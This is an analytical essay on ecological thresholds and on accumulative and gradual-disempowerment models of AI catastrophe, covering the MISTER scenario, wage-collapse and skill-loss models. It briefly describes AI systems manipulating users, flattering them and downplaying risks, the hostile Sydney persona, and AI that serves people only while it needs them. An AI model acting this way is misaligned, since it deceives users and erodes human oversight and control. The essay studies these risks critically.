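In *Thresholds for Ecological Responses to Global Change Do Not Emerge from Empirical Data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) combined 36 sets of results from earlier meta-analyses. These covered 4,601 effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing, measured in field experiments and observational studies. In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed as the pressure increased. The spread of responses changed significantly in eight, but the pattern fitted a threshold in only three: the effects of land use on mammal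 numbers, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. In none of the 36 did responses fall into two separate clusters, as one would expect if ecosystems were switching between two states.

Hillebrand and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated data that contained known thresholds. The methods worked well on clean data, but moderate noise was enough to hide many thresholds. Their study therefore shows that thresholds rarely stand out in the data people have, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base policy on them, but it doesn't show that thresholds are rare. The experiments seldom lasted longer than a few tens of generations of the organisms involved, although Hillebrand and colleagues see no strong reason to expect more thresholds over longer periods.

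Lade and colleagues object that pooling many cases can hide thresholds that exist in each of them. In the illustrative equation, suppose many societies start at full control, with values of $a$ spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, and all receive the same shock. A shock of 0.4 tips a quarter of them into decline, a shock of 0.5 tips half, and a shock of 0.6 tips three quarters. The average damage rises smoothly with the size of the shock, even though every society has a sharp threshold. If they all had $a = 0.5$, a shock just under 0.5 would tip none of them and one just over 0.5 would tip them all.

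The same arithmetic suggests that large, sudden failures are most likely in networks of similar, closely connected parts. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) argue in *Anticipating critical transitions* that networks of varied, loosely connected parts tend to change gradually, because each part tips at a different level of stress. When the parts are similar and closely connected, they help each other recover from local damage until the whole network collapses at once. Repeated recovery can then give a false impression of safety. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from repeated storms, but in the 1980s a disease killed the sea urchins that ate their algae, and the algae took over. Companies that all rely on a few similar AI models would be closer to a network of similar parts than companies that each work in their own way.

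Pooling is a weaker defence for shallow lakes, the standard example of alternative stable states. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes switch between clear and murky states, averaging several years of data should make the two groups easier to see. Instead, averaging made the relationship between nutrients and algae smoother. In the lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained 83% of the variation in algae using five-year averages, compared with 70% using single years. The researchers also simulated lakes with and without two stable states, and the real data matched the simulations without two stable states.

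This is strong evidence that two stable states are not the usual explanation for algae in shallow lakes. It doesn't rule them out in every lake, because only 99 lakes had the full five years of data, and the hysteresis in Lake Veluwe concerned plants rather than algae. The dispute continues, and *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still lists shallow lakes among the classic examples. Ecologists can measure and compare hundreds of lakes and still haven't settled the matter, so a confident claim about a threshold for human civilisation would need unusually good evidence.

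### Telling a threshold from steady decline

A sudden drop is weak evidence of a threshold between two stable states. Scheffer and Carpenter list three patterns that hint at one: a jump over time, measurements that fall into separate clusters, and two different relationships between a system and the conditions around it. Each can have other causes. If half of all insurers sacked their adjusters in the same month, they might be reacting to a new law or a sudden fall in the price of software. They might also be responding steeply but reversibly to a gradual change in price.

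Experiments can provide better evidence. One test is to start similar systems in different states, keep their conditions the same, and see whether they stay different. In the illustrative equation, societies that start at 0.35 and 0.25 move apart when $a = 0.3$. If there were no threshold, they would end up in the same state. Scheffer and Carpenter describe flooded gravel pits in England that stayed either clear or murky for decades, depending on how people had dug them, although other differences between the pits might also explain this.

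Another test is to disturb a system briefly and see whether the change lasts. Temporarily removing fish from one of the murky pits left its water clear for a long time. But slow recovery can look like a permanent change. Lake Zwemlust in the Netherlands stayed clear for six years after a similar intervention, then began to turn murky again. In Sparkling Lake in Wisconsin, researchers spent eight years removing an invasive crayfish, and the crayfish population then stayed low for nearly 15 years. *Nine Lessons about Aquatic Invasive Species from the North Temperate Lakes* reports that statistical modelling still did not establish whether the lake had two stable states or a simple threshold response.

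Researchers can also change conditions gradually and then reverse the change. If the system returns along a different path, it may have hysteresis. The reversal must be slow enough for the system to keep up, because a system that responds with a delay will otherwise seem to follow a different path back.

Nobody can run these tests on civilisation as a whole, but researchers could try them on parts of it. They could compare insurers that use the same software under the same rules but have kept different numbers of adjusters. It would suggest a threshold if insurers with few adjusters keep losing them while the others rebuild, and a steady response to costs if they all drift towards the same number. An insurer could also suspend its claims system for a month to see whether its staff could do the work, then check a year later whether they had kept the skill. Training an adjuster takes time,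 so a failure to recover within the month would be weak evidence of a threshold.

Scheffer and Carpenter suggest that the burden of proof should perhaps fall on people who deny that a system has several stable states, because wrongly assuming that damage is easy to reverse can be disastrous. But in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for clear tipping points may overlook small changes that add up, because their idea of what is normal changes as well. For example, an insurer whose staff lose a little skill every year can become completely dependent on its software without crossing a threshold.

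## The accumulative hypothesis: growing fragility and a triggering event

A weakened society might carry on for years and then collapse after a shock it could once have absorbed. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) uses this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* to explain how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

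### Decisive and accumulative risk

According to Kasirzadeh, most writing on existential risk from AI assumes the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by one superintelligent system, leads to catastrophe. Her example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine kills everyone because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain material it can use.

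Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. No single AI system has to be especially powerful. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total. She also hopes to reconcile people who study harms such as discrimination, disinformation and surveillance with people who study existential risk. The two groups often argue about priorities, but if those harms can build up to a catastrophe, they are partly working on the same problem.

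The argument has six premises:

1. AI causes many lesser harms.
2. The harms interact and make each other worse.
3. They weaken society faster than it recovers.
4. There is a critical threshold beyond which a weakened society is liable to collapse.
5. An ordinary shock then causes the collapse.
6. Nobody can undo the collapse.

As Sienicki and Sienicki stress about all such pathways, evidence for one premise is not necessarily evidence for the next. If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is about 26%. If the last premise has only a 10% chance, the total falls to about 3%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the conclusion depends on its weakest premise.

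### The perfect storm MISTER

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The name comes from the initials of its harms.

| Harm | What happens by 2040 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make rational public debate nearly impossible | Misuse |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens | Misuse |
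| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves | Deliberate use by governments |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems amplify market swings | Automation that works as intended, and trading systems that interact badly |
| Rights infringement | AI systems invade people's privacy and profile them unfairly | Deliberate use and faulty systems |

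An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The damage spreads through what Kasirzadeh calls the economic, political and military subsystems. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already destabilised, and the crash leads to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Governments busy with crises at home cannot coordinate a response. Desperate or opportunistic states and armed groups therefore attack their neighbours, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

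Each step in this chain is possible, but only if the responses that could stop it fail. Exchanges could suspend trading, for example, and rival states could decide that a war would be too damaging. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

### Do the harms make each other worse?

The premise that AI causes lesser harms is the easiest to accept. Kasirzadeh cites documented cases, such as racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health. The harms in the MISTER scenario are much larger, however, and the loss of 40% of jobs is an assumption.

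Harms that build up slowly are also hard to measure. When a chatbot user becomes isolated, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may be using it because they are isolated. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that this kind of difficulty is not evidence that the risk is absent. Nor does it support the claim that the risk exists. The paper also points out that counting small failures does not fully capture accumulation, because their order matters and a later response can correct an earlier mistake.

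Interaction can make a big difference. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with a risk score between 0 and 1. For three equally important harms, one version of the score is

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = -4 + (x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + c\,(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3).$$

Each $x$ is 1 if that harm is present and 0 if absent, and $c$ is how strongly each pair of harms interacts. One harm alone gives a score of 0.05. All three give 0.27 if they don't interact ($c = 0$) and 0.88 if $c = 1$. The score rises steeply even though the equation has no threshold.

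Nobody has estimated these numbers for real harms, and some interactions could be negative. If $c$ is −0.5, the three harms together score only 0.08. MISTER contains plausible examples of harms that weaken each other. People who distrust everything they see online are harder to fool with a fake video. In the scenario's 2040, the world economy has also split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs with separate technology and finance. Kasirzadeh treats the split as another source of instability, but it should also make it harder for a crash in one bloc to spread to the other.

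### Does resilience keep falling?

A society can suffer steady harm without declining indefinitely if its recovery grows with the damage. Suppose it starts with 100 points of resilience, or ability to absorb disruption and correct itself. AI-related harms remove 6 points a year, and each year the society regains 20% of whatever it had lost by the start of that year. The loss settles at 6/0.2 = 30 points, so resilience levels off at 70. It would keep falling only if the harms grew or recovery weakened.

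Kasirzadeh argues that accumulating damage reduces society's capacity for self-correction, which weakens recovery. If the society at 70 points starts to regain only 10% of its losses each year, its resilience drops below 50 in the eleventh year and eventually settles at 40. But this premise depends on repeated harm making a society worse at repair, and it might instead teach people to recover better. If they came to regain 30% a year, resilience would settle at 80.

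Archaeology offers some evidence that frequent downturns make societies more resilient. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (2024), Riris, Silva and colleagues studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of human activity. Populations that suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding later ones and recovering from them.

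This counts against the assumption that trouble always leaves a society weaker, but the comparison with AI is loose. The typical downturn lasted about a century, and the known causes included drought and migration. Disinformation could be worse in one respect, because it damages people's ability to recognise the problem. The sample may also favour resilient populations, since a population that never recovers has no later downturns to count. *Collapse recovery* (2024) argues more pessimistically from the same research that modern civilisation might be slow to recover from collapse because it has little experience of doing so.

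A society can also lose resilience without getting any practice. Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics, who adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction, uses financial crises as a model. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not prompt stricter rules. The system seemed robust until reserves had fallen too far. This is the best argument for the premise because it explains why people might not respond to growing fragility. Regulators have since adopted stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a shock.

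### The threshold and the trigger

Kasirzadeh says that evaluating critical thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper. She suggests setting them using risk assessments, historical precedents, expert consensus and monitoring, and updating them as society changes. Analysts would be choosing these thresholds, as a regulator might choose the minimum share of refusals that people must review. But the argument needs a threshold that exists in society whether or not experts agree on it.

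In the paper's graph of escalating risk, the accumulative line zigzags as society partly recovers from each disruption, then rises sharply after a triggering event. Kasirzadeh notes that the time axis is "purely illustrative" and has no units, so the graph explains the hypothesis but isn't evidence for it. She also considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, and replies that monitoring could track critical thresholds, though someone would first have to locate them.

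The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. This could devastate a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the earlier weakening. The attack is also not the "modest perturbation" that the introduction describes. A better test would use a shock that today's societies would survive.

One such shock hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. Voltage rose quickly, power plants disconnected one after another, and both countries lost electricity. An expert report from ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, traced the blackout to several interacting factors. Faults can therefore combine and cascade much as Kasirzadeh describes. But no wider collapse followed, even though some places waited up to 16 hours for power, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.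 For the premise to hold, a similar blackout would have to do far more damage in a society with the distrust and unemployment of the MISTER scenario.

The Pueblo societies of the American Southwest provide better evidence that fragility can matter more than the size of the shock. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings to estimate how many trees people felled for building each year and how well the weather suited maize. Between about 500 and 1300, these societies went through five transformations, in which building slumped and people often changed where and how they lived. Over several decades before four of the five, fluctuations in tree-felling grew larger and faded more slowly, which suggests that the societies were taking longer to recover from disturbances. Two of the transformations came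 when conditions for maize were poor, but not as poor as some the same societies had already survived.

This fits the pattern of growing fragility followed by an ordinary shock, although tree-felling is an indirect measure of social stability and the researchers can only speculate about what caused the fragility. The last transformation, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region, was an exception. It coincided with a severe climatic downturn and did not follow clear signs of fragility.

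### Irreversible collapse or severe crisis?

After the earlier transformations, Pueblo people developed new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery, and the last farmers to leave moved south and southeast. They did not lose the ability to build a society, so even good evidence of fragility and collapse is not evidence that the collapse is permanent.

MISTER ends with a "potential for irreversible collapse", but Kasirzadeh gives no detailed reason why people could not repair the grids and rebuild their institutions over the following decades. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies around the world. This shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that recovery would fail. Interconnection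 also allows less damaged regions to send food, equipment and engineers.

Recovery could still take a very long time. *Collapse recovery* estimates roughly 500 to 2,000 years for the more complex downturns of the past. But in the philosopher Toby Ord's typology, as *Civilizational collapse* summarises it, a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it is unrecoverable. MISTER makes a reasonable case for a severe global crisis but not for an irreversible one. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, called accumulative catastrophic risk, which does not need the last premise.

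Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. But the decisive hypothesis has one advantage, because in the paperclip story the machine itself stops people from recovering. Nothing in MISTER does this, so the accumulative hypothesis needs a separate explanation of why recovery would keep failing.

### Misuse and misaligned automation

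Much of the harm in MISTER comes from AI systems that do what their users want, such as a propagandist's chatbot or a government surveillance system that works as officials intended. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore broader than the idea that misaligned automation builds up until people lose control.

Some of the scenario involves misaligned automation. Trading systems amplify market swings that their owners don't want, and recommendation systems may manipulate users to hold their attention. During the crisis, small errors in AI systems grow and spread to healthcare and communications. But the trigger is a deliberate attack, and most of the disinformation that prevents a response also comes from misuse. Mass unemployment is not clearly a case of either misalignment or misuse, because the automation may do just what employers want. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025)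 nevertheless links declining shared prosperity to accumulative risk, on the grounds that it can fuel polarisation and instability.

The outcome also differs from Christiano's "whimper", in which institutions keep running but people can no longer change their direction. In MISTER, people lose control because the institutions they would use to exercise it break down.

### A later risk pathway

Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tried to make the hypothesis more explicit. Chin adopts Kasirzadeh's definition for what he calls gradual or accumulative loss of control, then describes a pathway from a hazard (AI systems with general capabilities) to an event (AI displaces human labour) to a consequence (humans lose autonomy). In the paper's flowchart, capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and many can no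 longer afford basic necessities.

This adds intermediate steps that people could observe and try to prevent. Chin argues that acting at the start of the pathway would be difficult because capable AI is largely desirable. Most safeguards would have to come later, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. He also classifies the risk as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many interacting agents. This is closer to misaligned automation than MISTER is, because it leaves out deliberate attacks.

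But the pathway leaves out much of what distinguishes the accumulative hypothesis. It follows a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which people become economically unnecessary, and includes no separate shock, measure of resilience or threshold. Chin assigns no probabilities to the pathway's steps.

Chin cites the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, as a precedent. After automated trading had spread for years, a large sell order and the automated trading that followed it erased almost $1 trillion from the American stock market in minutes. Prices rebounded within half an hour, so the episode supports the idea that sudden failure can follow gradual automation, but not that the failure would be permanent.

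## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose influence while courts, shops and power grids keep working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot function without them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI removed these needs, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

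People now keep institutions roughly in line with what they want partly through explicit control, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have implicit control because they do the institutions' work. For example, an insurer has to treat its adjusters well enough to keep them, and an adjuster can refuse to reject a valid claim. Nobody designed these limits as safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook them because no society has ever been without them, which also makes the argument hard to test.

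### Work and income

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can influence what the economy produces because they have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI did that work more cheaply, the money would go to whoever owned the AI.

Firms would have strong reasons to replace workers with software. They can copy software and run it all night, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or pay payroll taxes on it. An insurer that insisted on human oversight might lose customers to one that didn't. Expecting automation could also speed it up. If students think software will soon assess claims, few will train as adjusters, and insurers will then have little choice but to buy the software.

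Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at almost any cognitive task. Economists usually reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, its supply is limited, so it is more productive to leave some jobs to people. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that people would in principle be employable at some wage. But he said employing them might be more trouble than it was worth, just as firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

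People could start to lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. The market will reward those teams if they are more productive, even if their work reflects human values less well.

### A threshold for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the clearest economic threshold in this literature. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In the paper's model, the economy combines many small tasks. Machines and people do the automated tasks equally well, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another, just as extra flour cannot replace missing eggs. Human work earns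 high wages as long as it is the scarce input.

Let $K$ be the amount of capital (machines and computers), $L$ the amount of labour, and $\Phi$ the share of tasks that machines can do. As $\Phi$ rises, the economy spreads its capital over more tasks and crowds its workers into fewer. Each automated task gets $K/\Phi$ units of capital, and each remaining task gets $L/(1-\Phi)$ units of labour. Labour stops being scarce when these are equal, which happens at

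$$\hat{\Phi} = \frac{K/L}{1+K/L}.$$

The threshold is 50% if there is as much capital as labour, and 10/11, or about 91%, if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond the threshold, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some take on automated tasks, where a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an economy with strongly complementary tasks and ten times as much capital as labour. It expresses output and wages as multiples of their levels before automation.

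| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 82% of tasks, then fall by 85% as that share rises to about 91%, even though the remaining tasks still require people. Someone tracking wages up to the peak would have seen them only rise. After the fall, wages are back where they started, but the economy is eleven times as large.

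This early collapse depends on the assumption that automation outpaces investment. The table keeps capital fixed. If capital grew to 100 times the amount of labour, the threshold would move to 99%. If investors could instantly supply all the capital worth having, wages would keep rising until machines could do the last task, and only then collapse.

Whether machines ever take over that last task depends on whether some tasks will always be too complex for them. In one scenario from Korinek and Suh, some tasks always are, and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so wages rise forever. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years or after five, and wages collapse before that point. In a fourth, automation surges and then slows, so wages collapse and then recover as investment catches up. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough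 jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

The recovery in the fourth scenario means that an economy can cross the wage threshold in both directions, so crossing it doesn't by itself make the loss permanent. The loss would be permanent only if machines became able to do everything, or if people lost something else during the slump that they could not regain, such as political power.

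Governments could come to depend less on workers even if wages don't fall. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models EU countries, assuming that firms can get unlimited capital at a constant cost. In the model, automation raises wages but reduces labour's share of income, and governments lose revenue because they tax labour more heavily than capital. A government that wanted to replace the lost revenue would have a reason to tax something other than workers.

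### Governments and citizens

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people because they relied on the people for taxes and soldiers. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools. A ruler who needs an army has to avoid antagonising the families its soldiers come from, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and weapons would remove the check that such refusals provide, while AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

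The best evidence for this mechanism comes from "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that AI profits could play the same role as oil, and proposes taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. But it exaggerates in describing most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Many citizens of the Gulf states live comfortably but have little political power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

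Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, so oil income does not always make a government unresponsive. Retired people also fit the theory poorly. They do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. Neither example settles the matter, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners live among younger people whom the state needs and who expect to grow old themselves.

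### Ideas that spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, customs and values as well as art. Many harmful ideas win people's attention, but the harm has been limited because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them. AI could weaken this limit, because systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep an idea circulating whether or not it benefited its human audience. They could also refine manipulative messages faster than people learned to resist them.

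One early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these stories ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. It is also weak evidence that ideas can spread without people, because it became famous through human readers who enjoyed the stories.

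### How one loss weakens resistance elsewhere

A healthy institution can sometimes correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do damage. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly lobby against rules that protect workers and pay for advertising that makes the change seem natural.

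Even a successful correction in one area can reduce people's influence in another. Suppose automation ends most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. A household that used to pay £10,000 a year in tax now receives £20,000. It has far more to lose by opposing the government, and the government has less to lose by ignoring it. Duvenaud suggested to 80,000 Hours that citizens might also spend much of their time campaigning for larger payments, which would give officials a reason to limit citizens' influence. Likewise, a government that could suppress manipulative AI content would have more control over what its citizens read about the government.

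This is a disempowerment spiral, but feedback could also help people keep control. Voters who still control the state can tax AI companies and fund independent journalism, which helps them retain that control. Kulveit and colleagues show that the harmful loops are possible but don't estimate whether they would be stronger than the helpful ones. They also say little about organised resistance, a gap Jedlička also finds in Kasirzadeh's account.

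### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, one much worse than the other. In the first, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of what happens. Suppose human income doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, and the rest of the growth goes to computing projects that serve no human purpose. People would then direct only a tenth of the economy. In government, relative disempowerment might mean less crime and better public services, but elections that change very little. For culture, the paper compares this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom have better means than ever to make and share traditional art but remain marginal in the countries where they live.

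In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. For example, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy. If human income doubled while the price of food and housing tripled, people could afford less of both. They might also live under laws too complex for anyone to understand, or a government that treated them as a nuisance.

Relative disempowerment does not always lead to absolute disempowerment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) helps show when it might by modeling a bargain between people and AI over a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before AI. An AI system that places no value on human welfare will give up resources only to keep people's cooperation, and the share it gives up will be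 at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. So exchange can keep people as well off as before only while AI would produce less than 80% of its full output without human help. If resources in human hands became 20 times as productive, the limit would rise to 95%. Once AI needs no human help, exchange no longer protects people, however productive they have become.

These figures assume that the cost of sustaining human workers stays below the share people need, and that people cannot threaten the AI with other kinds of losses. In the model, if AI needs an input that many competing groups can supply, the groups undercut one another and none gains much. People who are individually replaceable would therefore benefit little even if AI needed humans as a species.

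### Would aligned assistants be enough?

The main objection is that much of this seems avoidable if everyone has a cheap and capable AI assistant that is fully aligned with them. It could invest their savings, read draft laws and warn them when a policy would reduce their influence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that such systems could represent people in lawmaking that they can't follow themselves, which might reflect their interests better than occasional elections.

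Tom Davidson argues this in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes from the online discussion of the paper. He argues that people who lose their wages can still own capital, and aligned AI can invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from endless copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. People would also keep most of the spending power that shapes culture, and would tend to copy those who were visibly thriving. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, responds similarly to worries about disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits.

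Davidson expects ownership to become concentrated, and so thinks a few people will probably become very powerful while everyone else loses influence. To most people, that might feel much like the disempowerment of humanity, but a small elite could still change course. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI assistants warned them about it, and guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

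Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that aligned assistants are "the biggest reason for hope", but said they might not be enough, partly because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate, as before some wars. Suppose ten insurers could each save £3 million a year by dismissing their human reviewers, but each insurer that did so would damage trust in insurance, costing all ten £1 million each. Any one insurer would gain £2 million by dismissing its reviewers, whatever the others did, but if all ten did it, each would end up £7 million worse off. Even if a perfectly honest assistant explained this to every insurer, each would still have the same incentive to dismiss its reviewers.

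The insurers need a binding agreement. Assistants could make one easier to negotiate and monitor, and ten firms under one regulator could probably reach one. Davidson expects world leaders to cooperate for similar reasons, since they are few and deal with one another repeatedly. The argument is weaker for rival states, which have no regulator above them.

Duvenaud's other reason is that powerful institutions may not let people have fully aligned assistants. Most governments would want AI to refuse to help build a bomb, but they might also want it to refuse to help organise an effective protest, while keeping unrestricted systems for themselves. Even without such rules, companies and governments could afford far more AI than an individual. Today, someone who sues a large company faces human lawyers and may find an equally clever one to hire. If legal skill depended on computing power, the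 company could buy more of it than the person suing.

Ownership is also less secure than it looks. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on courts and police to protect those investments. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has no say in how the government spends it. English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, though, so their decline is a poor model for a change that nobody notices.

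There is some evidence that a group of AI models can be misaligned even when each model in it is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the ethical principles that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude. Organisations made up of several such models met business goals more effectively than single models but scored worse on ethics. Großmann notes that the experiments did not establish that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with.

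Critics also complain that the steps from capable AI to powerless people are underspecified. Kulveit and colleagues list many incentives but rarely say how strong they are or which ones matter most. This makes it hard to tell a world heading for disempowerment from one in which AI helps people govern themselves better. The paper proposes some measures, though, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of popular content that people create. These would track delegation better than they track loss of influence, since an insurer could let AI make every decision and still be able to overrule it.

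In a set of notes, Davidson tries to fill in the steps, imagining a world where AI does not seek power but remains somewhat misaligned. About 20 companies compete to sell AI, and many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on truthful assistants deploy less AI and gradually lose ground. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected. Its assistants give people what they ask for in the moment, a weaker kind of alignment than the objection requires.

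Both sides agree that well-aligned assistants would help, but they disagree about whether assistants are enough once institutions no longer need the people those assistants advise. Davidson relies on property, votes and official positions continuing to give people influence. Kulveit and colleagues think that they do so partly because people can strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders, and an assistant cannot restore those powers by giving good advice. Mohseni's argument suggests that the answer depends on who would enforce the law after people had lost this leverage. Laws that remained binding would still protect them, but the enforcers could be AI systems or the few people who controlled them. Whether those enforcers cared about the public would then matter more than the loyalty of anyone's personal assistant.

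## Delegation and the loss of human skill

People can keep the authority to overrule a system but lose the skill to judge when they should. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators get less practice as a machine does more, which leaves them less ready to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her argument to AI agents. Several models from 2026 express the argument mathematically, and in some of them skill collapses beyond a threshold.

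### How delegation can feed on itself

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a person who faces a long series of similar tasks, does some of them and hands the rest to AI. Let $\theta$ be the person's skill, from 0 to 1, $p$ the share of tasks delegated, and $\theta_a$ the skill of the AI. The expected error on a task is $(1-\theta)^2$ if the person does it and $(1-\theta_a)^2$ if the AI does. Skill and delegation then change together:

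$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the skill equation, the term $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning, which comes only from tasks the person still does and slows as there is less left to learn. The term $\Delta p\,\theta$ represents forgetting, which grows with delegation and with the amount of skill left to lose. $\Delta$ sets how strong forgetting is compared with learning. In the delegation equation, people delegate more while the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and less once they outperform it. $\kappa$ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

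Suppose an employer fixes the share of delegated work, so that only skill can change. Learning and forgetting balance at

$$\theta = \frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

If $\Delta = 2$, someone who always delegates 20% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.67, and someone who delegates half ends up with 0.33. An expert and a near-beginner who delegate the same share of tasks end up at the same level, because learning weakens and forgetting strengthens as skill rises, so the two balance at only one point. Delegating a fixed share of tasks therefore lowers people's skill, but it doesn't trap those who start with little.

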